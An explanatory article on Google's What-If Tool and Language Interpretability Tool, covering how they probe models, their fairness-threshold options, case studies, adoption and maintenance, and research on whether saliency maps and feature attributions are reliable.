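# The What-If Tool and LIT: how James Wexler's model-probing tools were received, and their limits

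## What do the What-If Tool and LIT do?

The What-If Tool (WIT) and the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) are free, open-source programs for examining machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples how to make predictions. Google released WIT in 2018 and LIT in 2020. Both provide a visual interface in a web browser or a notebook (an interactive document that runs code). A user loads data, views the model's prediction for each example, then changes an example and checks whether the prediction changes.

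James Wexler, a software engineer at Google, led the work on WIT and was joint first author, with Ian Tenney, of the eleven-author paper on LIT. Wexler's group, People + AI Research (PAIR), wanted more people to be able to test machine-learning models. Checking a "what if" question usually meant writing one-off code, which shut out non-programmers, as Wexler (2018) explained in the launch post, *The What-If Tool*. The post credits Mahima Pushkarna with the interface design and Jimbo Wilson with work on Facets, the component that draws the data. Wexler also supported WIT after its release, announcing new versions and answering users' questions from 2019 to 2023, according to the forum index at Google Groups' *What-If Tool*.

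### Why WIT treats a model as a black box

A black-box tool sends a model an example and collects the score that comes back, without examining the arithmetic in between. Many research tools of the time instead drew pictures of a neural network's internal layers. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019), the research paper on the program, gives practical reasons for the black-box approach. People often have no access to a model's internals. A tool that needs only inputs and outputs also works with almost any classifier (a model that sorts examples into categories) or regression model (one that predicts a number). And in usability studies, people generally did not want to write model-specific code, which a view of the internals would have required.

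The drawback is that WIT can show that a prediction changed but not how the model computed it. Version 1.5 reduced this limitation slightly. Wexler announced in *What-If Tool 1.5 released* (2019) that WIT could now display attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction, as long as the user's own model code or Google's cloud service supplied them.

### One person in the Census data

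The paper's running example uses the UCI Census dataset, a standard practice set from the 1994 US census. Each record describes one person by features such as age, education, occupation and weekly hours, and the model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Wexler and colleagues loaded 500 records and two models, a neural network and a simpler linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. They picked a person for whom the two models gave opposite answers. The linear model predicted high income, but the neural network predicted low income because its score for high income was 0.336, below the default cut-off of 0.5.

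This person had a capital gain (profit from selling assets such as shares) of $3,411. Changing that figure to $20,000 in WIT's editor and rerunning the models raised the network's score to 0.991, which flipped its prediction. This is consistent with the network having learned that larger capital gains go with higher incomes.

Then they looked up the nearest counterfactual, which in WIT is the most similar record in the loaded data that receives a different prediction. It belonged to a slightly younger person who worked longer hours. Raising the capital gain had produced a high-income prediction, but this person received one with a capital gain of 0.

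A partial dependence plot explains this. WIT runs the model on the selected person at a series of values for one feature, holding the others fixed, and plots the scores. The linear model's score only rises as the capital gain rises, but the neural network's score is lower for a small gain than for no gain, and higher for a large one. About 90% of the people in the data report a gain of zero, while the rest report gains of up to 100,000, and the network learned to more or less ignore the zeros. The paper is slightly inconsistent about zero gains, describing them in one place as a sign of high income and in another as not necessarily a sign of high or low income. The second description fits the data better, since nearly everyone reports zero and most people in the dataset have low incomes.

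A user could easily miss this pattern. By default, WIT plots a numeric feature at ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If the data runs from $0 to $100,000, the points are about $11,000 apart, and a dip around $3,411 falls between the first two. The user can set a narrower range by hand, but would first have to suspect that there was something to find in that range.

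The edit changed only one feature, so that feature must have caused the change in score. The counterfactual is a real record that differs in age, hours and capital gain at once, so comparing the two records cannot show which difference mattered. The paper also warns that "counterfactual" does not have its causal sense here. WIT tests what the model would predict for a different input, but a person's actual income might not change in the same way.

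### How WIT decides who is similar

To find the most similar record, WIT computes a distance for each feature. For a numeric feature, it takes the absolute difference between the two records and divides it by the feature's standard deviation (its typical spread) across the dataset. For a categorical feature such as occupation, the distance is 0 if the values match, and otherwise it is the probability that any two records in the dataset share a value for that feature. WIT then combines the distances with either the L1 norm, which is a plain sum, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. L1 is the default because it is easier for non-experts to understand.

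Here is the calculation for two invented people, with invented figures for the dataset:

| Feature | Ana | Ben | Dataset figure | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 42 | 36 | standard deviation 12 | 0.5 |
| Hours per week | 40 | 50 | standard deviation 10 | 1.0 |
| Capital gain | 3,000 | 0 | standard deviation 7,500 | 0.4 |
| Occupation | sales | clerical | chance of a match 0.1 | 0.1 |
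| Marital status | married | married | chance of a match 0.4 | 0 |

The L1 distance is 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.0. The L2 distance is √(0.25 + 1 + 0.16 + 0.01), or about 1.19.

Because of the categorical rule, nearest counterfactuals will tend to differ in columns where two random records rarely match, whether or not those columns matter much to the model. If 90% of records list the same country, two random records match at least 81% of the time, so a difference in country adds at least 0.81 to the distance. A difference in occupation adds only 0.1 in the example above, and a column with hundreds of evenly spread values would add almost nothing. Since version 1.4, users have been able to replace the built-in rule with their own distance function, written in Python, as Wexler noted in *What-If Tool 1.4 released* (2019).

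### Slices, costs and thresholds

Single records show little about how a model treats groups, so WIT divides the data into slices, which are subsets with particular feature values, such as women, or women of one race. For each slice, it reports accuracy, false positives (wrong "yes" predictions) and false negatives (wrong "no" predictions).

The number of false positives and false negatives a model makes depends on the classification threshold, the score above which its output counts as a "yes". WIT users set how bad one error is relative to the other through the cost ratio, the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. If the ratio is c, the best threshold minimises c × (false positives) + (false negatives) on the loaded data. Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* uses the example of a model that decides which patients need intensive care.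 A patient the model misses could die, which is a reason to set the ratio below 1. For a door that unlocks when it recognises a face, a ratio of 3 would mean that admitting a stranger is three times as bad as keeping a resident out.

Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data* applies this to a linear model and 5,000 test records. The best threshold was 0.4 with a cost ratio of 1 and 0.77 with a ratio of 2. If the model's scores were accurate probabilities, the best threshold for a cost ratio c would in theory be c/(1 + c), which gives 0.5 and 0.67. WIT fits thresholds to the data the user has loaded, so they need checking on a larger sample, as the walkthrough advises.

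WIT has five strategies for setting thresholds when the data is in slices:

| Strategy | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Single threshold | Uses one threshold for everybody, based only on the cost ratio |
| Group thresholds | Gives each slice its own threshold, based only on the cost ratio |
| Demographic parity | Gives a "yes" to a similar share of each slice |
| Equal opportunity | Gives a "yes" to a similar share of the people in each slice who merit one (but see below) |
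| Equal accuracy | Makes a similar share of predictions correct in each slice |

In the walkthrough, the model predicted high income for 28% of men and 10% of women at a threshold of 0.5. If a bank used these predictions to grant loans, clicking the demographic parity button would change the threshold to 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women, so that 16% of each group got loans. To find these thresholds, WIT raises one group's threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and, at each step, finds the threshold for the other group that best matches the approval rate. It then keeps the pair whose errors cost the least. The new thresholds deny loans to more men who merit them and grant loans to more women who don't.

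Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had already argued that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other. They also argued that where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity would rule out even a perfect model that lent to exactly the people who repay. They proposed equal opportunity as a better test.

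WIT has a button for equal opportunity too, but the WIT paper defines the term oddly. It asks for similar percentages of correct predictions in each slice among the data points "predicted as positive classifications". Read literally, this is equal precision: of the people who get loans, the same share repay in each group. Hardt and colleagues require equal true positive rates, so that of the people who would repay, the same share get loans in each group. Write Y = 1 for someone who would repay, Ŷ = 1 for someone the model approves, and A for the group. Their condition is

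Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1),

while equal precision swaps Y and Ŷ.

The two can differ widely. In an invented example, 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women would repay a loan. The bank lends to 40 of the men, of whom 36 repay, and to 10 of the women, of whom 9 repay. Precision is 90% for both groups, but 72% of the creditworthy men get a loan, compared with 45% of the creditworthy women.

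Google's other material mostly supports the standard definition. Robinson, in *Building ML models for everyone*, a Google Cloud guide to WIT, writes that the button will "ensure an equal true positive rate across data slices". Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an earlier interactive page whose approach WIT generalises, also compares groups among people who would pay back a loan. Weinberger's *Playing with AI Fairness*, an essay on WIT's own site, is inconsistent. It first describes equal opportunity as approving the same share of good risks among men and women, but a few paragraphs later as being wrong about approved applicants equally often, which is equal precision again.

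Most likely the button equalises true positive rates and the paper's definition is badly worded, since the paper cites Hardt and colleagues for it. A user can check by pressing the button and calculating the rates from the error counts on screen. This is worth doing anyway, because version 1.4 sometimes applied the right thresholds to the wrong slices, a bug that Wexler reported fixed four days after announcing the release.

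### What LIT added

WIT suits data with named columns. Text has no such columns to adjust, and a language model may produce a summary or link a pronoun to a noun instead of giving a single score as a classifier would. In *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, Wexler and Tenney (2020) said the particular problems of language models were the reason for a second tool. LIT now also handles images and tables, and has been renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool.

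To use LIT, the user writes a short Python script declaring the model's inputs and outputs, and the interface shows the panels that fit them. If the model returns internal values, such as its attention patterns (how strongly it connects each word to the others), LIT can display those too, so it is not strictly a black-box tool.

One of LIT's main additions is the saliency map, which scores each word by its supposed importance to a prediction. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, tried this on a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They found 56 reviews containing "not", all of which the model had labelled correctly. To check whether it handled negation, they opened one negative review: "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The saliency map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". They then edited the sentence. Deleting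 "not" gave a strongly positive score, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" gave a mildly positive one. These edits are better evidence than the map because they show how the model's score changed when the words did.

LIT can also generate the changed sentences. WIT can only pick its nearest counterfactual from the loaded data, but LIT can swap words ("great" for "terrible"), translate a sentence into another language and back to get a paraphrase, or search for small changes that fool the model. These new sentences have no labels, so the user has to decide the right answer for each.

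Users can compare two models on the same data, or one model on two examples, side by side. Tenney and colleagues used this comparison to look for gender bias in a model that decides whom a pronoun refers to. Each sentence in their test set, Winogender, has a pronoun and two people it might refer to, one of them named by occupation. In an invented sentence of this type, "The technician told the customer that she would finish the repair by noon", "she" is the technician.

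They selected occupations in which women hold fewer than 25% of US jobs, then split the results by pronoun and by correct answer. When the correct answer was the person with the occupation, the model resolved male pronouns correctly 83% of the time and female pronouns 37.5% of the time. Overall accuracy would have obscured this gap, because the model did well wherever the right answer matched the stereotype. To see how the gap arises in a particular sentence, a user can view the male and female versions side by side and compare the probabilities the model gives to the technician and the customer.

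## Who used the tools, and did they help people find faults and unfairness?

The census example above is a demonstration on practice data. The best evidence that WIT helps with other models comes from three case studies in the WIT paper. Two involve staff at a large technology company that the paper does not name, and one involves a group of students.

### Two bugs and a model of police stops

A machine-learning researcher wanted to know how different features affected a regression model already in production. The researcher loaded 2,000 random test records, edited some values by hand and then looked at partial dependence plots. One feature, which the researcher expected to matter a lot, had a completely flat plot for every record, which suggested that the model was ignoring it. The researcher went through the code and found a bug that stopped the feature from reaching the model when it made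 live predictions. Wexler and colleagues report that the bug had gone unnoticed for some time.

A software engineer used WIT to compare two versions of a model that predicts a patient's health metric from inputs that include an earlier measurement of the same metric and the time since then. The older version's predictions were almost always higher than the newer version's. The engineer plotted the training data and found that the final measurement was almost always higher than the initial one in the older dataset, but not in the newer one. The code that prepared the older data had swapped the two measurements, so the older version had learned to predict the earlier measurement from the later one. Its test scores looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the test data.

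This second bug is a good reason to look at individual predictions. A larger test set would not have exposed it, since the swap would have affected every record there too. But a scatterplot and a comparison of two models revealed the bug, and an engineer could produce both with a little code. WIT made it easier to look, but the engineer still had to notice that the pattern was odd.

The students, who were taking MIT's Foundations of Information Policy course, wanted to know whether the Boston police stopped and frisked people fairly. They trained a linear classifier on a public dataset of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015 to predict whether an officer frisked or searched the person. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the time and place, and the officer's name. The students had not planned to study the officers much, but for many records the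 nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer's ID and the date and time. They concluded that the officer mattered more to the prediction than age, gender or race.

WIT's distance rule weakens the evidence for this conclusion. Because the data includes so many officers, a different officer adds almost nothing to the distance between two records, while a different race adds much more. WIT would therefore tend to pick counterfactuals with a different officer even if race had a larger effect on the model. The students also looked at records with scores close to 0.5, where a small change to any feature can flip the prediction. They also edited records by hand, and they may well have been right about the officers. But because the classifier was linear, they could have checked by comparing its weights directly.

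Wexler's team chose these three stories, and the paper doesn't say how many people used WIT on their models and found nothing. Nobody gave the same models to people using other tools for comparison. The stories show that WIT can expose a serious bug, but not how often it does. I give more weight to the two bugs than to the police model, because each bug could be traced to an error in the code.

### Who could use WIT

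Wexler and colleagues originally hoped that data journalists, activists and civil society groups would use WIT. After testing, they settled for people with some machine-learning experience, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers. The audience "ended up being more technical" because users must supply a trained model and a dataset. WIT had removed much of the coding, but an activist who suspects a bank's model of discrimination usually has no copy of the model to load. We Count, an inclusive-design project, includes WIT in a list of learning resources and rates its readability "Expert".

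The team's user research ran for 15 months. Inside the company, four teams and eight individuals who were already building models tried a prototype. They set it up with their own models and data, explored it while thinking aloud, and then used it at work for two to three weeks before an interview. After the public release, the team held a workshop for five novices who brought their own data, and another at Harvard that drew more than 70 people.

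This research improved the design. In an early version, moving a classification threshold immediately rearranged all the data points on screen, which confused users, so the team replaced the points in that view with simpler charts and tables of errors. Some users also wanted WIT to automatically find outliers and subsets of the data where the model performed poorly, which suggests that searching by hand was a burden. But the paper does not report how many participants found a fault or whether they understood their models better afterwards, and it gives no figures from the follow-up surveys for either workshop.

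There is less evidence of this kind for LIT. The examples in its paper are demonstrations by its developers. Wexler invited users to join a LIT study in July 2022, according to Google Groups' *lit annoucements*, but the invitation contains no results.

### Teaching and industry

WIT was convenient for teaching because a class could start from a ready-made model. PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!* offers demos that run in a browser with the model and data already loaded. Workshop materials on GitHub for ComputeFest 2019 include a notebook on COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The materials link to ProPublica's article accusing COMPAS of racial bias and to a published rebuttal. Wexler (2020) announced in *What-If Tool 1.7 release and redesigned website* that the WIT website had 12 tutorials by June 2020.

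Huber, a student at the University of British Columbia, praised WIT's versatility in a class talk in November 2019, *The What-If Tool (WIT)*, but complained that points overlapped on screen with as few as 150 records. Huber also thought the limit of about 100,000 records was too low, and said that WIT worked easily only with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Google later addressed the record limit in version 1.8.0, which could load ten times as many records, according to Wexler's *WIT 1.8.0 launched* (2021).

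The TensorFlow complaint was already partly out of date. In 2019, Robinson and Wexler announced in *Introducing the What-If Tool for Cloud AI Platform models* that Google Cloud customers could connect their models to WIT with a single command, including models built with XGBoost and scikit-learn, two popular non-Google libraries. Their example was a model that decides mortgage applications. They expected demand from finance, healthcare and other industries, but gave no number of customers.

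Other signs of uptake are weak. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists WIT, but a listing doesn't show that anybody used it. On PAIR's GitHub page in December 2025, WIT had 983 stars (user bookmarks) and LIT had about 3,600. WIT's forum on Google Groups had only 42 threads. Of the 30 most recent, one has fairness in its title, and most of the users' questions are about installing WIT, connecting a model or exporting results.

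### How long Google kept the tools up

WIT's last release on GitHub, version 1.8.1, came out on 12 October 2021. RepositoryStats, an index of GitHub projects, counted only six changes to the code between January 2022 and February 2025. In November 2026, 1.8.1 was still the newest notebook version on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages. In a thread about models with several inputs, *Is there some demo about Uses Predict API that with multi params?* (guo, 2022), another user asked whether WIT would support them. Wexler replied, "We have no plans to add new features such as this," and suggested a workaround.

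Development of LIT continued for longer. Version 1.3 appeared on 22 October 2024, according to SourceForge (2024), and Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) followed on 20 December. PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page still listed 1.3.1 as the latest version in November 2026. In March 2026, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page on GitHub described the project as "under active development by a small team", but nearly two years without a release suggest that development has slowed.

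LIT also took over some of WIT's functions. According to PAIR's *Releases* page, LIT 0.4 added partial dependence plots, separate thresholds for different groups, and controls for demographic parity and equal opportunity. WIT users who need newer software can therefore do much of the same work in LIT.

Google shut down the old AI Platform prediction service in April 2025 and deleted the models on it, so the 2019 link to WIT no longer works. Google Cloud also deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. This paid cloud feature, which is separate from WIT, calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Google suggests that customers switch to SHAP or LIME, two open-source methods for the same job, so the shutdown doesn't imply that Google thinks such explanations are useless.

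Developers often stop maintaining tools of this type. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) examined 62 open-source fairness projects and found that only 20 were actively maintained. An unmaintained tool can still work, but it gets harder to install as the software it depends on changes.

### A test against a rival

Ahn and Lin (2019) compared WIT with their own tool, FairSight, which helps people make fairer rankings. They recruited 20 people aged 23 to 30, mostly graduate students who knew some machine learning. Each person used both tools, in random order, after a 25-minute tutorial and 15 minutes of exploring. The scenario was a bank deciding which applicants would repay a loan, with the goal of protecting women from discrimination.

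Participants used FairSight to select the best candidates from a pool of 250, but used WIT to classify applicants as qualified or not. Ahn and Lin set 15 questions and compared accuracy on the nine that WIT had the functions to answer. Participants scored 95% with FairSight and 80% with WIT, or about 8.6 and 7.2 correct answers out of nine. They also rated FairSight as significantly easier to understand and more useful. WIT did relatively well at explaining individual cases, but participants found comparing several outcomes harder.

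Ahn and Lin had a stake in the result because they designed FairSight, and they based 12 of the 15 questions on the framework they had used to design it. An answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on screen, such as a fairness score. This test measures how quickly newcomers can find information in a tool, and WIT is probably harder to learn. It doesn't measure whether either tool helps an engineer discover a bug that nobody has asked about, as happened in WIT's case studies.

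### What practitioners do with fairness toolkits

Lee and Singh (2021) compared six open-source fairness toolkits and asked practitioners what they needed. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that they found a steep learning curve and little guidance on choosing a tool. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024), a study of why practitioners adopt these toolkits, cites them as finding a mismatch between the toolkits and practitioners' needs. Neither summary attributes these problems to WIT in particular.

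Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched eleven practitioners try IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. None had used a fairness toolkit before. They built a model from data on about 650 Portuguese school students, to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring, and then looked for unfairness in it. The study mentions WIT as a popular toolkit but did not test it.

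Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This often fails because other features can stand in for the missing one, and none of the seven considered this. Most participants copied code from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to think through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would imply.

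AIF360 and Fairlearn require more programming than WIT, so complaints about their code don't apply to WIT. The misconceptions probably do, since they came from the practitioners. WIT might at least help when practitioners remove sex from a model's inputs, because they can keep it in the loaded data and check whether error rates still differ between men and women.

Deng and colleagues also found some support for visual tools. Six participants praised a dashboard that Fairlearn offered at the time. One had felt uneasy about the toolkit because "I can't really see what it's doing", and became more comfortable after seeing the charts. Others thought charts would help them persuade managers.

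### What the metrics leave out

A more basic objection is that fairness metrics depend on earlier decisions about what to predict, which data to use and what counts as a good outcome. A tool that adjusts thresholds cannot show whether those decisions were sensible. Deng and colleagues warn of the "solutionism trap", a term Selbst and colleagues used earlier for assuming that technology alone can solve a fairness problem.

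In the Boston police model, for example, the labels record whether an officer frisked someone, not whether the officer had a good reason. The students reported that under their equal opportunity analysis, White people had the most advantage, Black people were at a slight disadvantage and Asian people at a significant one. But equal opportunity compares people who merit a particular outcome, and the only evidence that someone "merited" a frisk was that the police had frisked them. If the students had equalised the rates, the model would have copied police decisions, including the unjustified ones, equally well for each group. The data also leaves out everyone the police chose not to stop, so it can't show whether officers stopped some groups on weaker grounds.

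Toolkits can also influence how people frame a problem. In the tutoring study, five of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, switched to sorting students into categories after realising that AIF360 and Fairlearn supported this better. A school can use predicted grades to rank students by need, but a yes-or-no label groups a student who is struggling badly with one who is just below the cut-off. WIT could have a similar effect, since its fairness strategies work only for yes-or-no predictions.

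One reply is that a tool should inform these decisions but leave them to people. Ahn and Lin similarly argue that a tool should leave room for human judgement and knowledge of the field, because there is no generally accepted way to trade fairness against accuracy. WIT does this by letting the user choose among several definitions of fairness. But users may not give the choice much thought. In a survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside their interviews, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

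Deng and colleagues think better toolkits could help. They suggest adding warnings about common mistakes, checklists, guidance on particular laws and uses, and questions such as "should we build ML in the first place?" These ideas are reasonable, but the study did not test them. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that they told participants to build a model, which left little room to ask whether the school needed one.

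Another suggestion is to involve more people. Participants wanted advice from education experts and lawyers, and 21 of 27 survey respondents said they would consult legal and regulatory experts about a fairness issue. A visual tool like WIT could help with these conversations, because a chart is easier for a teacher to follow than code. The students whose tutoring is at stake could take part too, but only if the school or its engineers invited them and loaded the model into the tool.

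## Can the explanations on screen be trusted?

A chart can be easy to follow and still misrepresent the model. Most of the published criticism concerns saliency maps, so it applies more to LIT than to WIT, whose paper describes none. WIT's main explanations come from editing a record, finding a nearest counterfactual or plotting partial dependence, all of which use the model's real outputs. The exception is the attribution scores that WIT could display from version 1.5, which other software had to calculate.

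### How a saliency map scores words

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. A saliency method condenses the model's response to those numbers into one score per word. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues used LIT to display four such methods side by side.

The simplest uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's score f changes as each number in the input changes slightly. Write x for the whole sentence, xᵢ for the embedding of word i, and ∇ᵢf(x) for the gradient at that word. The Grad-L2 method takes the length of ∇ᵢf(x), the square root of the sum of its squares. A length is never negative, so Grad-L2 can't show whether a word pushes the score up or down. Gradient-times-input keeps the sign:

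sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

Both methods can miss an important input if the score has levelled off. Suppose a model has one input, and its score rises in step with the input from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient-times-input is also 0, even though the input is the only reason the score is 1. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline b, which stands for missing information, to the real input:

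sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(b + α(x − b)) dα

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is how much the input raised the score. In general, integrated gradients scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. The user has to choose the baseline. Tenney and colleagues note that the method also requires extra code in LIT, because it manipulates parts of the model directly.

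LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients. For a sentence, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the sentence, each with a random set of words masked or deleted.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the score from which words are present.
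5. Use the linear model's weight for each word as that word's saliency.

### Do the maps depend on the model?

A saliency map doesn't help with debugging if a broken model would produce the same map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this problem on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), using PAIR's published code for the saliency methods.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing learned was left. A variant randomised a single layer at a time and left the others as trained. The other test shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it fitted more than 95% of them. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change a lot in both tests.

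They compared the maps before and after with several measures. They calculated Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, both with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps as pictures. They also correlated histograms of gradients, which summarise the edges in each map.

Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, a method that uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model.

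For gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the rank correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the maps stayed similar when signs were ignored, and a person could still make out the bird in the photo. Multiplying by the input explains much of this similarity. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit's outline appears for any network.

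LIT offers three of these methods for text: plain gradients, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. The four methods that Bastings and colleagues displayed do not include the two that clearly failed. The 2018 tests did not cover LIME.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the task. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, a correct map highlights the digit, but a random network's map may well do so too, so the two maps can match even when the method isn't at fault. They built tasks in which the correct map should look different. In one, they paired photos from two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random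 one.

So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods, and they agree that a method is useless for debugging if it ignores the model. A user with an ordinary photo of one object would still see much the same map if the network had learned nothing.

A second reply matters more for LIT. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the tests on BERT, a Google language model, trained on the same collection of film reviews that LIT's developers used in their example. Integrated gradients did respond when the model's weights were randomised, and the typical similarity between the old and new maps was close to zero. They attribute this to the way a text map adds up the scores across each word's embedding, which mostly cancels out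 the effects of multiplying by the input. The best-known complaint about integrated gradients on images therefore doesn't carry over to LIT's text maps. But passing this test doesn't show that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the model and still highlight the wrong words.

### Do the maps find the words that matter?

Jasmijn Bastings, who also co-wrote the LIT paper, led a more demanding test. It begins with a film review that mentions "eastwood". Grad-L2 gave this word the highest score in the sentence, gradient-times-input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle, all for the same BERT model. A developer who suspected that the model was reacting to actors' names could not tell from these scores whether it was.

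Normally nobody knows the correct map. Bastings and colleagues got around this by planting shortcuts. They added made-up words to some of the training texts and let those words decide the label. In the simplest version, one word meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In harder versions, a word counted only if a second word was also present, or the order of two words decided the label. The trained models scored close to 100% on test texts where only the shortcut indicated the label, while models trained without the shortcuts scored 50%. The trained models were therefore relying on the planted words, so a good map should rank those words at the top.

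The table shows the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top. Each range covers nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. An LSTM is an older type of neural network.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-L2 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients (best baseline for each model) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

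Grad-L2, which some researchers had dismissed because its scores have no sign, was clearly the best choice for BERT but a poor one for the LSTM on most of the harder shortcuts. Small settings also mattered, since averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length cut the score to between 0.34 and 0.46.

This is the most useful evidence for LIT users, because it comes from tests of the methods LIT displays, run on the kind of model LIT was built for. Users can also run this kind of test themselves by planting a shortcut in their own data and checking which method finds it. The results come from a single training run per model and from English texts with two possible labels. Both networks are tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for the large language models that LIT's later Sequence Salience feature handles.

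Users often don't know what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image models to rely on a planted hospital tag, striped pattern or blurred background. Saliency maps usually highlighted the tag and stripes when the test image contained them, but were less reliable for the blur. They also tended to highlight the tag for models that ignored it. If the image had no tag, the map gave little sign that anything was wrong with the model.

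The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A control group saw only the predictions. Some participants saw a saliency map made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Others saw the most influential training images, or the results of TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. Wexler co-wrote the 2018 paper on TCAV.

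People who weren't warned about planted signals gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. The explanations made them warier, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only the TCAV users rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the missing information, but often in a form people can't see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 sound ones on pictures of simple shapes, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. With saliency maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This qualifies the 2022 result but doesn't help a LIT user much, because training such a classifier requires many models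 with the fault, and someone who could build those would already know what the fault was.

### Why a score can't predict the effect of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive score can be a very unreliable sign that more of a feature would raise the prediction, which is how people often read it. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, as defined above, and linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem applies to both integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that divides the prediction among the features.

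In a hypothetical example, two loan models use only income, and both give a score of 0.1 at an income of zero and 0.7 at $50,000. The first model's score is still rising at $50,000, while the second's peaked at $40,000 and is falling. With zero as the baseline, completeness requires that income receive an attribution of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in both models. An applicant who earns $50,000 would therefore get the same explanation from both, even though a small raise would help only under the first model.

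The theorem generalises this. Suppose a user tries to tell from the score which of two behaviours a model has near a given input. Call the chance of recognising one behaviour the specificity and the chance of recognising the other the sensitivity, each for the least favourable model. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the input and any other way far from it. Neural networks usually meet this condition, but linear models don't.

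Ordinary networks might behave better than a worst-case theorem suggests, so the team also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, though none of text. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

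*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if the functions depend on a group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

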